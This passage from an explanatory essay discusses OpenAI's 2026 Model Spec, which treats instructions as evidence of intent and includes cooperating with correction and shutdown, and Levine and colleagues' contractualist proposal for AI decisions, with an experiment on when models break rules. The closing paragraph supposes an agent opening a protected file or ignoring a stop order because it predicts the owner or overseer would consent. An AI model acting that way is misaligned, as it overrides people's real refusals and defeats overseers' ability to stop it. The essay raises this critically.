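The AI Act tells companies what people must be able to do, while OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that conversations, memories and other context should also inform a model's view of what people want.

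If an instruction is treated as evidence of what a person wants, other evidence can outweigh it, as with Milli and colleagues' inferring robot. If a user asks for a file to be deleted and the conversation makes clear that they named the wrong one, the model should say so. But the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop a model, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Models can therefore interpret what they are asked to do, within limits that OpenAI sets, but cannot decide whether a person may stop them. This makes sense given the arguments above, because a faulty model might also misinterpret what people want.

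It is harder to say how a model should handle a close case. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when the decision is difficult.

### Deferring to what people would agree to

Most decisions affect more people than the one giving instructions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should aim for what everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions, an idea philosophers call contractualism. One solution economists have worked out for simple cases is to choose the option with the largest product of each person's gain. Suppose one plan for a shared office gives two people gains of 8 and 1, and another gives them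 4 each. The first has the larger total, 9 against 8, but the second has the larger product, 16 against 8, so they would agree on the second.

Nobody can negotiate before every decision, so Levine and colleagues borrow from resource-rational analysis the idea of trading accuracy against mental effort. A system could arrange an actual discussion when the stakes are high, simulate one when they are lower, or apply an existing rule when the situation is ordinary. They regard many rules as the stored results of earlier agreements. A town's ban on noise after 10 p.m. usually matches what neighbors would have agreed to. But if all the neighbors have been invited to a New Year's party and are happy with a late night, the rule no longer serves its purpose. This view of rules is close to the ecological view of heuristics.

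In one experiment, four language models had to make 240 decisions that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague nobody can reach. Following the usual rule was best for everyone in the easy half of the cases, while breaking it was best in the hard half. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. When the models first chose between the two methods, their accuracy and answer length fell in between.

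The researchers wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves, using the outcome of an imagined negotiation as the standard for the hard ones. The near-perfect score therefore shows that models can follow this method, but not that people would endorse the results. Someone who thinks a protected file should stay closed without its owner's permission would mark many of the same answers wrong. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs testing on a wider range of moral conflicts and on cases that represent what agents encounter.

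Simulating a negotiation also requires knowing what each person wants, which again means inferring wants from behavior, and someone has to decide who takes part. A system also has to recognize that a case is unusual before it can decide to think harder about it, which is difficult when it doesn't know about the unusual feature.

The greatest risk for oversight is that an agent could substitute imagined consent for a real refusal. It might open the protected file because it wrongly predicts that the owner would have agreed. It might even ignore an order to stop because it predicts that the overseer would approve after hearing its reasons. Levine and colleagues want limits on what agents may do to others, but a limit that an agent derives from its own simulation fails when the simulation is wrong. People negotiating over how agents should behave would probably foresee this, and one of their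 first agreements would be that an agent stops when someone tells it to.
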